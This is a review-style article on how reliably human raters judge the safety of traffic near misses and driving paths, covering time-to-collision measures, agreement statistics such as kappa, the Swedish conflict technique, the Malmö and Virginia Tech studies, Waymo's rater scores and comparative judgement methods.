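# Can people reliably judge the safety of complex multi-actor scenes?

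## What raters are asked to judge, and how their agreement is measured

A multi-actor scene is a period in which several people, vehicles or AI agents affect one another. People in several jobs have to judge how safe such scenes were. Road-safety analysts grade near misses from video, and referees decide whether a tackle was a foul. Companies developing automated cars pay people to score how a vehicle drove, and developers of AI agents have staff read logs of what the agents did. Anyone who makes such a judgement is a rater, whatever their training. Engineers, leagues and software teams act on these judgements, so it matters whether raters agree and whether they are right.

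Road-traffic researchers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and a traffic scene makes a good running example. A car turns left across the oncoming lane at a junction. A cyclist is riding straight through from the other direction, and a pedestrian has just stepped onto the crossing in the street the car is entering. The driver brakes, and all three continue without a collision. A rater watches ten seconds of video and has to judge how safe the scene was.

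### Four questions in one

The rater could be answering any of four questions:

1. What happened? (Who moved where, who braked, whose paths crossed.)
2. How likely was harm?
3. How bad would the harm have been?
4. Did each actor behave well?

The answers can easily differ for the same event. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018), a manual for roadside observers, contrasts a bump between cars in a car park, which almost never injures anyone inside, with a near miss between a cyclist and a fast heavy truck. The near miss is more worrying, even though only the bump was a collision. Behaviour is a separate question, since a driver can run a red light on an empty road, and a careful driver can come within a metre of a child who runs out.

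The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Researcher Dictionary for Safety Critical Event Video Reduction Data* (2015) is the codebook for a large American study that put cameras in volunteers' own cars. Analysts fill in separate fields for the triggering event, the outcome, the severity of any crash, each party's behaviour, and fault. The triggering event is "independent of fault". If car A is speeding and car B crosses its path, analysts code B's crossing as the trigger, whatever they think of A's speed. The 2015 codebook grades the severity of crashes but not of near misses.

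McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, set out to supply one. They began by giving three experienced raters 76 near misses, with almost no guidance beyond a scale from 1 (critical) to 4 (low). One clip resembled the scene above: another car turned left across the path of the camera car in the rain. One rater gave it a 4, noting that the other car should have yielded but that the driver had reacted correctly. Another gave it a 1, citing the very rapid manoeuvre and the weather. The third gave it a 3, judging that more than a second was left before impact. These notes barely contradict one another. The first is mostly about conduct, while the other two are mostly about how close the collision was and give different weight to the rain.

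All three raters chose the same grade for 22% of the 76 clips, and eight clips received both the highest and lowest grades. Some of this disagreement surely came from the wording of the scale. Its top level was "very near miss or very high risk". McClafferty and Walker intended "near miss" to cover how imminent the collision was and "risk" to cover how much damage it could have done, so a rater could choose that grade based on either one. Even after they wrote fuller definitions, some raters still marked an event as severe because a collision could have caused injury, although the driver had had ample time to avoid it.

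Extra actors make this worse. Three actors form three pairs that could collide, and six form fifteen, while the question about conduct needs a separate answer for every actor. A single grade has to combine all of these judgments into one number. Researchers have mostly avoided the difficulty. McClafferty and Walker left out any event in which one conflict led directly to another, and the codebook has room for three parties, with an instruction to pick the three at greatest risk if there are more. Scenes with pedestrians or cyclists are also scarce in the data. *SynSHRP2* (2025), a dataset built from the same driving study, has 6,531 crashes and near misses, of which 233 involve a turn across another's path, 115 a pedestrian and 48 a cyclist.

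### Near misses, traffic conflicts and time to collision

A near miss is an event that almost led to a collision or other harm. Driving researchers usually call it a "near-crash". McClafferty and Walker count an event as a near-crash if there was no crash, nobody planned the manoeuvre that caused the conflict, and at least one party had to brake, steer or accelerate rapidly to avoid a crash. "Rapidly" often means within about two seconds, though they do not treat that as a hard limit.

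A traffic conflict is a broader idea. Researchers at a 1977 workshop in Oslo defined it as an observable situation in which road users come so close in space and time that they risk colliding if their movements stay the same, and Laureshyn and Várhelyi still use this definition. The definition does not require a last-second swerve, and most conflicts end with somebody easing off the accelerator.

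Both definitions need some way to express "close", and the usual one is time. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed grading traffic events by the time left until the two vehicles would collide. Time to collision, or TTC, is the seconds remaining if both road users keep their present speed and direction. Suppose the pedestrian has frozen in the car's lane, 15 metres ahead, and the car is closing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h):

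TTC = 15 m ÷ 10 m/s = 1.5 s

Time to collision (TTC) changes from moment to moment, so an analyst has to choose which moment to use. *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts* (Johnsson and Laureshyn, 2022) describes the two main choices: the lowest TTC during the encounter, and the TTC at the instant somebody starts to brake or swerve, which the Swedish technique calls time to accident.

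The choice of measure affects how severe an event appears. Suppose the driver starts braking at the 15-metre mark, so that time to accident is 1.5 seconds whatever follows. If the car slows at 4 metres per second squared, a figure researchers have assumed for normal braking, it stops 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian, and TTC falls to a minimum of about 1.1 seconds. If it slows at 8, the figure assumed for an emergency stop, it stops almost 9 metres short and TTC never drops below 1.5 seconds. The Dutch conflict technique, as *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* describes it, treats a minimum below 1.5 seconds as critical. Gentler braking therefore produces a critical event and harder braking does not, even though the initial danger is the same. According to the same review, a good evasive action can make a severe situation look mild.

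TTC is also defined only while two road users are on a collision course. Suppose the car clears the cyclist's path half a second before the cyclist gets there, and neither slows down. There is no TTC to compute, and the event isn't a near-crash by the definition above because nobody took evasive action, though most people watching would still find it alarming. For cases like this, analysts use post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving the other's path and the other arriving. Here it is 0.5 seconds, and the Dutch technique counts anything under one second as critical.

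Johnsson and Laureshyn point out that the assumption of constant speed and heading often fails at junctions where the road layout, the manoeuvre or a traffic light requires people to adjust both. For example, a driver partway through a turn does not intend to continue straight in the direction the car is pointing.

TTC helps answer only one of the four questions, how likely harm was. A pedestrian 1.5 seconds from a truck and a pedestrian 1.5 seconds from a bicycle have the same TTC. In the Dutch technique, a trained observer grades the potential injury separately. The Swedish technique combines time to accident with speed, which accounts for part of the difference in severity.

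### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether different raters, or one rater on two occasions, judge the same scene the same way. Validity is whether their judgements track what the researcher wants to measure, such as the real chance of harm. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, describe reliability as agreement between raters and validity as agreement between a rater and a gold standard.

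Unlike crashes, near misses leave no damage or injuries to measure, so there is no gold standard for checking raters' judgments of them. Kraay and Oppe (1983) wrote in *Background and Development of the Conflict Method* that "unsafety as such is not visible." An observer sees movements and has to interpret them as dangerous or not. Kraay and Oppe concluded that researchers need explicit rules linking each visible cue to a degree of severity, and that getting observers to agree is not enough to establish those rules.

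Agreement between raters does not show that their ratings are correct. Two raters who both grade clips by how hard the driver braked will agree almost every time, but McClafferty and Walker regard the size of the evasive manoeuvre as a poor guide to severity, because drivers often overreact or underreact. Those raters would be reliable but wrong about severity. Raters are less likely to be accurate without agreeing, because if two of them give the same clip a 1 and a 4 on the same question, at least one has misjudged it.

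Without a direct standard, researchers test validity indirectly. They check whether junctions with more conflicts also have more accidents, or they compare how conflicts and accidents unfold. In *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, researchers had raters grade 2,000 near misses by severity, then compared each grade with real crashes and with ordinary driving. Because these tests assess groups of events, a rater could misgrade many individual clips and still produce a count that rises and falls with accidents.

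### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of clips on which two raters agree. Its weakness is that raters who guess will agree some of the time as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the agreement the raters reached, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

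The correction matters most when the event is rare, as near misses are. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* covers the driving study behind the Virginia Tech codebook. Researchers ran detection algorithms over 5,512,900 trip files, checked the hits by hand, and found 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near misses, or roughly one event for every 1,300 trips.

Take two raters who each watch 1,000 clips and flag the near misses:

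| | Rater B flags it | Rater B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A does not | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The two raters agree on 980 clips out of 1,000, so Pₒ is 0.98. Most of this agreement could arise by chance, because each rater flags only 2% of clips. Two people flagging 2% at random would both flag a clip 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02) and both leave it unflagged 96.04% of the time (0.98 × 0.98), so Pₑ is 0.9608. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

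If near misses had made up half the clips, with the same 20 disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.96. *Chance corrected agreement* (2022) shows how rarity can also inflate raw agreement, using a simulation of raters who agree purely by luck. As the thing they are looking for becomes very rare, their raw agreement rises towards 100% while kappa stays at zero.

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this is a fault in kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala consider a low kappa alongside high raw agreement a paradox that needs a remedy, and they recommend the B-statistic instead. The B-statistic for the table above is 0.98, as is AC1, an alternative from the statistician Kilem Gwet. Gwet (2013) attacked Klaus Krippendorff, the author of a rival measure, for defending the low values as justified. Agreement on the same 1,000 clips is therefore 0.49 or 0.98 depending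 on the statistic, and readers can learn very little from a reported agreement of 0.98 without knowing which statistic was used.

For near misses, the lower figure seems less misleading, because the raters' job is to pick them out from the 970 uneventful clips. Of the 20 clips that rater A flagged, rater B flagged only 10. A sensible fix, which Shankar and Bangdiwala credit to Domenic Cicchetti and Alvan Feinstein, is to report agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. Here, agreement is clearly poor on the positive decisions, at 50%, and 99% on the negative ones.

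Kappa depends on the clips as well as the raters. A lab that fills its test set with dramatic footage will get a higher kappa than one that samples ordinary driving, even if the same people rate both sets with the same skill. Comparing kappas across studies is therefore risky, and a high kappa on hand-picked clips may not hold for ordinary driving.

Cohen's kappa handles two raters and treats every disagreement as equally serious. Other statistics relax those limits:

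- Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, who need not be the same people for every clip.
- Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing ratings, and it can count a 1 against a 4 as a bigger disagreement than a 1 against a 2.
- The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between scenes, with the remainder coming from differences between raters and from noise.

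Johnsson and Laureshyn used an intraclass correlation to compare the moments that four observers, and then an algorithm, marked as the start of an evasive action. They cite the usual bands: below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. They chose the absolute-agreement version, which gives a lower figure if one rater always scores one point harsher than another. A looser version isn't lowered by that difference as long as both raters put the scenes in the same order. Both versions give lower figures when all the clips are about equally dangerous, much as rarity lowers kappa.

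### Three views and what divides them

Some researchers hold that people can grade danger consistently if they receive initial and refresher training on shared definitions. Others think people are bad at giving absolute scores but good at saying which of two behaviours is safer, so they use a formula such as the Bradley–Terry model to turn many of these comparisons into a score for each behaviour. Others would rely on physical measures such as time-to-collision (TTC) and on written rules, with as little human opinion as possible.

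Five questions separate them:

1. Do raters who agree with one another also judge danger correctly?
2. Does knowing how a scene ended change the judgement, by making the ending look predictable (hindsight bias) or by colouring the verdict on the people involved (outcome bias)?
3. Do expertise and video replay help when many people are moving at once?
4. Does choosing the safer of two behaviours capture the risk in a near miss, when neither of them ended in harm?
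5. Can people judge the safety of AI agents from a record of what the agents read, said and did?

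## The view that trained observers can grade near misses consistently

Most of the evidence for this view comes from road-safety researchers, who have trained people to spot and grade near misses since the late 1960s. Perkins and Harris of General Motors began counting evasive actions at junctions in 1967, and many later American teams looked for brake lights and lane changes. Two people can easily agree that a brake light came on, but Lightburn (1984) points out in *The Development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* that the lights come on at a deceleration below 0.1 g, roughly an eighth of an emergency stop. A count of brake lights therefore mixes ordinary slowing with near misses. Later teams added a grade for severity, which required observers who would give the same grades.

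### How a Swedish observer grades a conflict

Researchers at Lund University developed the Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique in the 1970s, and Laureshyn and Várhelyi describe the procedure in their manual. The observer stands near a junction with a watch, a pencil and a stack of forms, and works through five steps for each conflict:

1. Notice that two road users are on a collision course and that one of them has braked, swerved or done something else to avoid it.
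2. Decide which of them acted first.
3. Estimate that road user's speed, and their distance from the point where the two would have collided, at the moment the action began.
4. Look up the time to accident for that speed and distance in a printed table.
5. Find the point where time and speed meet on a diagram divided into numbered severity levels. Level 26 is the threshold for a serious conflict.

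The observer then sketches the event and writes a short description of it.

If a driver going 35 km/h starts braking 15 metres from a pedestrian, the observer reads 1.5 seconds off the table. An observer who misjudged the distance as 10 metres would read 1.0 seconds, and one who misjudged the speed as 40 km/h would read 1.4. Observers therefore measure the distances between a few landmarks when they first arrive at a site, and they can check their speed estimates against a radar gun.

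Speed can outweigh time in the final grade. In one of the manual's sample conflicts, a car and a cyclist who had ridden through a red light had 1.1 seconds left at 32 km/h, and the conflict scores 26. In another, a cyclist and a turning car had less time left, 0.8 seconds, but the conflict scores 25 because the speed was 11 km/h.

The rule about who acted first works badly for pedestrians. If the pedestrian jumps back before the driver brakes, the observer has to enter the pedestrian's walking speed in the diagram, and the severity drops even though the car was just as fast and close. Laureshyn and Várhelyi acknowledge the problem. One researcher has proposed always using the motor vehicle's speed in such cases, and another would lower the threshold for a serious conflict by one or two levels.

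Training takes a full week. Trainees attend lectures, practise on recorded conflicts, observe real traffic and calibrate their judgements. The skill fades, so they need refresher training. According to the manual, observers should work for an hour or two between breaks, and one observer can cover a simple four-way junction with up to about 22,000 vehicles a day. When engineers want to compare a junction before and after a change, the same person should observe it both times and should have had no part in planning the change.

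An early test of this training was promising but very small. The Lund researcher Hydén compared five observers' notes with a video of the same junction and found errors in 15% of the judgements. Lightburn later re-examined Hydén's ten situations and found that only two of the five observers had separated all the conflicts from the non-conflicts, and neither had graded every conflict correctly.

### Tests on film

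Lightburn, of the University of Nottingham, wanted to know whether ordinary people could record conflicts. British local authorities already hired casual workers to count traffic, but a survey of all 85 accident investigation units in England and Wales found that none had used them to record conflicts. The units doubted that casual workers would be accurate enough.

Lightburn gave 42 students about an hour of training and showed them 72 film clips, each under 30 seconds long. A single conflict appeared in 59 of the clips, and the other 13 had none. Experts had watched the clips several times and agreed on a grade from 0 to 4 for each conflict. The students graded the clips on three different days, so she could compare each student with the experts, with the other students, and with their own earlier answers.

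The students spotted about 88% of the conflicts but gave the experts' grade only about half the time. Most of their mistakes were one grade too low. They did worst in the middle of the scale, matching the experts on 28% of grade 2 conflicts and 20% of grade 3 conflicts. Lightburn suspected that the grade descriptions overlapped, and that the students may have graded events lower because they knew none of the clips ended in an accident.

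The correlation between a student's own grades on different days ranged from 0.30 to 0.91. It averaged 0.65 between the first two days and 0.75 between the second and third. Keeping only the best half of the students raised the latter average to 0.82, and keeping only the best four raised it to 0.88. Selecting students by their results always raises such averages, but Lightburn found that students who did poorly on the second day mostly did poorly on the third as well, so a short film test can screen out weak observers before they start work.

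Her second study changed the method of grading. Ten recruits gave each conflict an overall grade, as before. Another ten recorded four separate things:

- how much time was left when the evasive action began
- how hard the driver braked or swerved
- whether the driver did one of these or both
- how close the vehicles were at the end, in car lengths (an earlier version in feet had proved less reliable)

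A table then converted the four answers into a grade. With this method, the observers' grades correlated at 0.80 with their own earlier grades, compared with 0.73 for the other group, and at 0.76 with the experts' grades, compared with 0.66. Part of the gain comes from the table, since two observers can describe an event differently and still get the same grade.

Lightburn then took the recruits to two real junctions. Both groups had identified over 90% of the conflicts in the laboratory, but at the roadside the group using the four factors identified 63% and the other group 53%. Some of the drop occurred because observers noted slightly different times, so Lightburn could not always match their records. But observers also missed conflicts while writing down the previous one, which did not happen in the laboratory because the experimenter stopped the film.

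The highest agreement figures in this literature also come from film. In *The traffic conflict technique* (1984), researchers had two groups of people rate the severity of the same filmed conflicts three times each. The correlations between raters, and between one rater's repeated ratings, ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. These figures are excellent, but correlations can be high even when one rater is consistently harsher than another, and people who see the same clips three times may remember their earlier ratings.

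The same researchers compared the ratings with an objective measure of severity and found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.66. The ratings were so steady that carelessness cannot explain why the correlations were not higher. The raters were consistently responding to something that the measure captured only in part. The rest could have been a real element of danger that the measure left out, or a bias they all shared.

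### Eight teams at the same junctions

In the summer of 1983, eight teams from eight countries stood at three junctions in the Swedish city of Malmö and recorded conflicts in the same traffic. Each team used its own technique for about 47 hours of observation over nine days (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984, *The Malmö Study*). The observers wore synchronised watches and almost all filled in a common form. A video camera recorded the junctions so the organisers could match the forms to events afterwards.

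Together, the teams recorded 973 different conflicts, but only 111 of these were recorded by four or more teams. The Swedish team recorded 93 conflicts and the British team 387. Correlations between pairs of teams ranged from 0.11 to 0.53, far below the figures from film.

These low correlations reflect disagreement about which events were recorded as well as how severe they were, because the analysts treated "not recorded" as another category alongside the grades. Grayson and colleagues concluded that the teams differed mainly in which events they noticed, and largely agreed on the severity of the events they recorded. The statistical analysis revealed a single common scale of severity, and each team's scores correlated with it at between 0.52 and 0.77. Among the more serious conflicts, those a given team had failed to record were spread along the whole scale. This suggests that the teams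 were not leaving events out because they seemed trivial, since those omissions should have clustered at the mild end.

This conclusion is probably a little too favorable. The German team put 220 of its 243 conflicts in its lowest category, and the Austrian team put 168 of its 182 there. Teams that put nearly everything in the lowest category will agree on most events whether or not they can tell a serious conflict from a mild one.

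On the other hand, Malmö was an unusually hard test. The teams defined conflicts differently, and some recorded minor events they would normally leave out of an assessment. The French observers had no training in spotting bicycle conflicts, and the British were used to rural and semi-urban junctions with few pedestrians. The low correlations are better evidence of differences between the eight techniques than of how well two people trained in the same technique would agree.

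The teams also agreed much more about the junctions than about single events. All eight recorded more conflicts at the second junction than at either of the other two, and the teams that wrote safety reports identified vehicles crossing at right angles as its main problem. Any of the teams would have given an engineer the same answer about which junction to fix first, but the engineer could not have relied on one team's grade for a particular near miss.

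### The Virginia Tech protocol

Grading individual events is what McClafferty and Walker set out to improve. After seeing how often raters disagreed when they relied on gut feeling, they wrote definitions based on approach speed, meaning how fast the two parties were closing on each other, and on the lowest time to collision (TTC):

| Level | Minimum approach speed | At least one of these must also be true |
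|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | 30 mph | Approach speed of 50 mph or more; TTC of 0.5 s or less; or the event meets the criteria for High and one party is especially vulnerable |
| 2. High | 15 mph | Approach speed of 35 mph or more; TTC of 1.0 s or less; or the event meets the criteria for Moderate and one party is especially vulnerable |
| 3. Moderate | None | Approach speed of 15 mph or more; TTC of 1.5 s or less; or the event meets the criteria for Lower and one party is especially vulnerable |
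| 4. Lower | None | Any other near miss |

A party counts as vulnerable if it is much lighter than the other or is unprotected, like a pedestrian facing a car. Bad weather and distracted driving affect the grade only if they change the speeds or the timing.

In the pedestrian example, minimum TTC alone made gentle braking look worse than hard braking. Under the Virginia Tech definitions, both events start as Moderate because the car was approaching at about 22 mph and rise to High because the other party was a pedestrian.

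McClafferty and Walker tested the definitions in three rounds, with new clips each time. The last row of the table below shows what would happen if three people picked levels at random.

| Round | Clips | All three raters agree | At least two agree | All within one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gut ratings | 76 | 22% | 75% | 66% |
| First full protocol | 32 | 9% | 66% | 53% |
| Revised protocol with examples | 32 | 25% | 94% | 75% |
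| Same protocol, larger test | 100 | 32% | 85% | 77% |
| Random choice | – | 6% | 63% | 34% |

Agreement got worse at first. One of the three raters was new, and all of them were still learning to estimate speeds and distances from video. They were unsure when to measure speed and how to calculate TTC when both parties were moving. McClafferty and Walker answered those questions in the revised protocol and put the criteria on a one-page chart. They also gave the raters 17 already graded near misses, with the speeds, distances and reasoning written out. The raters said they became more objective once they stopped trying to spread their grades evenly across the four levels.

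McClafferty and Walker conclude that raters can use the scale reliably. Their final figures are better than guesswork but only modestly better than gut feeling. Any two raters gave the same grade about 40% of the time at the start and 50% at the end. If the four levels were equally common, chance alone would produce 25% agreement, and kappa rose from about 0.20 to 0.33. Some of that rise could be luck, because the clips and one of the raters changed. At least two of the three raters agreed 85% of the time, but three people guessing among four equally common levels would do so 63% of the time.

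Agreement also varied widely between kinds of event. In the final round, the highest and lowest grades for a clip were 0.6 levels apart on average for conflicts with animals and 0.7 for rear-end conflicts. For conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, they were 1.5 levels apart, and random guessing would give about 1.9. McClafferty and Walker attribute the disagreement to the variety of these events and the poor view of them from inside the car, and they recommend extra training and checking. In normal use, a senior colleague would review every grade, and a manager could settle disagreements.

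### Is the observer just a measuring instrument?

Raters agreed best when researchers gave them narrow definitions, worked examples and time to practise. The events were also simple. Lightburn's clips each contained at most one conflict, the Virginia Tech clips showed single conflicts, and the Swedish observer calculates a single time and speed for each conflict. These results are good evidence that people can grade an encounter between two road users, but much weaker evidence that they can grade a scene in which six people are reacting to one another.

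One objection is that these studies show that physical measures are consistent, and that a person is just a cheap way of taking them. If a manual specifies which speed to estimate, which table to use and which grade to write down, the observer seems to be doing the work of a radar gun and a calculator.

This is partly true, since McClafferty and Walker reminded their raters before the final round to trust the numbers as far as possible. But trained observers do not simply follow the manual. When researchers checked serious Swedish conflicts with accurate video software, they often found that the road users had never been on a strict collision course and would have narrowly missed each other, yet the observers had counted these events. The observers also agreed fairly well about when a driver had started to brake, even when the speed data did not clearly show the moment. Laureshyn and Várhelyi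 conclude that observers have been "stretching" the formal rules and that subjective judgement plays an important part.

Grayson and colleagues found the same thing in Malmö. For 117 of the more serious conflicts, they compared the teams' shared severity scale with measurements from the video. TTC was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.60 after statistical rescaling. Adding the types of road user involved raised the correlation to 0.67, because observers treated conflicts with pedestrians as more severe. The Swedish team's grades tracked TTC less closely than the analysts had expected, even though its technique is based on estimating TTC.

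Judgement even enters the Virginia Tech reference examples. In one, the vehicles approached at 32 mph and TTC fell to 0.8 seconds. It is graded High, with a note that the TTC keeps it from being Critical. In another, the approach speed was 32.5 mph and TTC fell to 0.86 seconds, but the grade is Critical. By the written thresholds, both should be High. The second car was still closing at full speed at the most dangerous moment, while the first had slowed to about 12 mph. That would be a sensible reason to grade them differently, but the definitions don't include it.

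So the objection is wrong about what observers do, but those who defend observers have a problem too. If part of the agreement comes from judgement that nobody has written down, a new team could follow the manual exactly and still grade differently. Laureshyn and Várhelyi accept that the current definitions may not be enough for a computer to reproduce the observers' judgements. They still want a person involved because an observer, unlike a program, can react to a danger that nobody had thought to define.

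## The view that comparing two behaviours works better than scoring one

People who hold this view also want human judgement, but they think grades are a poor way to collect it. Even with McClafferty and Walker's final protocol, all three raters chose the same level only 32% of the time. A rater who grades an event has to decide how dangerous it was and then where that much danger belongs on the scale. A rater who only has to say which of two behaviours was safer can skip the second step.

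Much of the recent work comes from automated driving, where developers use people's judgements to rank and train planners, the parts of driving systems that choose a vehicle's path and speed. Researchers who favour comparison often criticise a scoring system from Waymo, the driverless-car company.

### How Waymo's raters score a path

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of rare driving situations, such as a flock of birds in the road or someone falling off a scooter. Waymo has published raters' scores for 479 of the recordings and uses private scores for others to rank planners on a public leaderboard. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the leaderboard is still open, though there is no formal competition in 2026.

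The scores come from a four-step process:

1. A rater watches the recording and marks the earliest moment when the problem is visible and the car has started to respond.
2. Software generates up to 64 paths that the car could have taken over the next five seconds, then narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12.
3. A rater picks three of these. At least one must be good driving, and the others should be different choices that may be worse.
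4. The rater scores each of the three from 0 to 10.

Every path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. The deductions add up, and a rater may take off more when a path has several faults at once.

Suppose one path almost hits a dog and has no other fault, while another brakes for no reason and then moves too slowly. The first loses 2 points for safety and the second loses 1 point for each minor fault, so both score 8. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path, so the near miss passes. The extra deductions don't clearly solve this, because they are meant for paths with several faults and this path has one. A path with all five kinds of fault loses 8 points and scores 2, so any lower score depends on the rater's discretion.

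In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) complained that the difference between a 7 and an 8 was unclear because Waymo had no public scoring rules. The rules are now public, but an 8 can still mean either a dangerous path or a slightly clumsy one.

It is also unclear how consistently the raters apply these rules. Xu and colleagues call the grading "rigorous" but do not report how closely raters agreed. Waymo's researchers restated the rules in a supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), again without a figure for agreement. The competition rules, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, refer to "a rater's score" for each path, which may mean only one person scored each path. Developers of planners therefore cannot tell whether a second rater would have given the same path an 8 or a 5.

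### From three scored paths to any path

A planner's path will rarely exactly match any of the three paths that a rater scored, so Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) measures how far the planner's path is from them.

The formula checks the car's position after three seconds and again after five. Around each scored path is a rectangular tolerance zone. For a car that starts at 11 metres per second (40 km/h) or faster, the five-second zone extends 1.8 metres to each side and 7.2 metres ahead and behind. At walking pace, it is half that size. A planner whose path is inside the zone gets the rater's full score. Outside it, the score falls quickly:

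score = rater's score × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the larger of the planner's sideways and lengthwise distances from the scored path, after each is divided by the tolerance. If a rater gave a path 10 and the planner ends up 2.16 metres to one side of it, d is 1.2 and the score is 6.3. At 2.7 metres, d is 1.5 and the score would be 3.2, but Waymo sets a minimum of 4. Xu and colleagues use the best result from the three scored paths and average the results for three and five seconds.

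The tolerance is generous, since 1.8 metres is roughly the width of a car. If a scored path passes a cyclist with a metre of clearance, a planner could hit the cyclist while staying within the zone and still receive the full 10.

The minimum score of 4 creates another problem. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the planner turns right when all three scored paths turn left, and it still gets a 4. By their description, a planner that exactly follows a path scored 1 also gets a 4. The competition rules apply the minimum only outside the tolerance zones, so under those rules the second planner would get a 1 and rank below the one that turned the wrong way.

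Waymo's best evidence for RFS comes from a simulator test in the supplement to *WOD-E2E*. The researchers had a simulated car follow the scored paths while other road users reacted to it, and they measured collisions, progress, driving off the road and similar outcomes. The path with the best RFS also did best on these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path with the lowest displacement error, which is the average distance from a single reference path.

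That result supports the raters but provides little evidence about the formula, because the car followed paths that people had already scored. It also fits the case for comparison rather well, since the 82% shows that people can pick the best path in a scene, and picking the best is a comparison even if the rater scores each path.

### Where comparison has beaten scoring

Researchers have turned comparisons into scores since at least the 1920s. One common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item a positive number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

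chance that a rater chooses A over B = a ÷ (a + b)

If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, raters should choose A 75% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the raters' choices. Multiplying every strength by ten would not change the predictions, so the strengths rank the items but don't show whether any of them is safe.

The main drawback of comparing items in pairs is the number of pairs. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, and a thousand form almost half a million. Best–worst scaling reduces the work by showing a rater four items at a time and asking for the best and the worst. If a rater picks A as best and D as worst, A ranks above the other three, and B and C both rank above D. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C.

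Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with a rating scale on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative each term was, either by scoring it from −4 to 4 or by picking the most positive and most negative of four terms. Both methods used the same total number of judgements. Kiritchenko and Mohammad then split each method's judgements into random halves and ranked the terms separately from each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best–worst scaling needed only about 30% as many judgements to reach 0.95.

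The difference was much larger for 83 positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong". For these, the correlation was 0.79 with best–worst scaling and 0.17 with the rating scale. The phrases probably differ little in how positive they are, and small differences are easy to lose on a nine-point scale. That could matter for near misses, where an engineer may need to distinguish between many events that all look fairly dangerous.

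When workers scored the same term twice, from minutes to days apart, they also changed their own score 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give no matching figure for best–worst scaling, so this result doesn't show that comparisons are more consistent over time.

Later experiments mostly point the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts handled each category of painting, and each expert both scored and compared the same works on qualities such as composition and brush technique. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the items identically. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

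The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 scores, so the better result took about twelve times as many judgements. Zhao and colleagues say the advantage remained when they equalised the numbers. But they still needed the scores. Two formulas for converting the comparisons into five-point scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.28 points. Anchoring both formulas to paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on cut the difference to 0.16.

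*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports a similar test on captions for photographs. People were faster and more consistent when they compared captions directly than when they scored them. To measure agreement the same way for both methods, the researchers converted each person's scores into comparisons.

The size of the advantage also depends on the scale used for scoring. *Baby Bear* (2024) tested several designs for scoring product reviews and found that a single slider or a single row of ordered options gave more consistent results than the alternatives. Some of the apparent gain from comparison could come from testing it against a poorly designed scale.

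None of these experiments used moving scenes. An expert can judge a painting without first working out what happened. In traffic, raters may notice different events, as the teams at Malmö did, and a rater who misses a cyclist will misjudge the scene whether scoring one path or comparing two.

### Asking whether a path adds a threat

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, tried a form of comparison on Waymo's recordings. Their method, FluidTest, shows a rater the planner's path and an expert's path through the same scene. The rater says whether the planner's path adds a threat absent from the expert's path, answering yes, no or not sure. The expert's path comes from the original recording. Waymo recorded both human and automated driving, so the "expert" may sometimes be another planner.

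The rater sees one second of front and rear video from before the decision, with the two paths overlaid. Most judgements take a few seconds.

Sun and colleagues selected 151 scenes from Waymo's published set. They left out scenes in which the future was obviously uncertain, the expert kept a constant speed, or camera errors put the paths in the wrong place. Five people then labelled the paths of a planner called Poutine. Three were researchers on the project, and their answers overlapped 79% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. The other two were less consistent and had trouble using a path overlaid on camera images to picture how the car would move.

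A kappa of 0.71 is far above the roughly 0.33 from the final Virginia Tech test, but the conditions were easier. Raters chose between two answers instead of four levels, and Sun and colleagues had already removed the most uncertain scenes. They also excluded "not sure" answers when measuring agreement, so the 0.71 covers only scenes that raters felt able to judge. Excluding those answers makes sense if a rater can't see enough to decide, but it removes the cases where people would be most likely to disagree.

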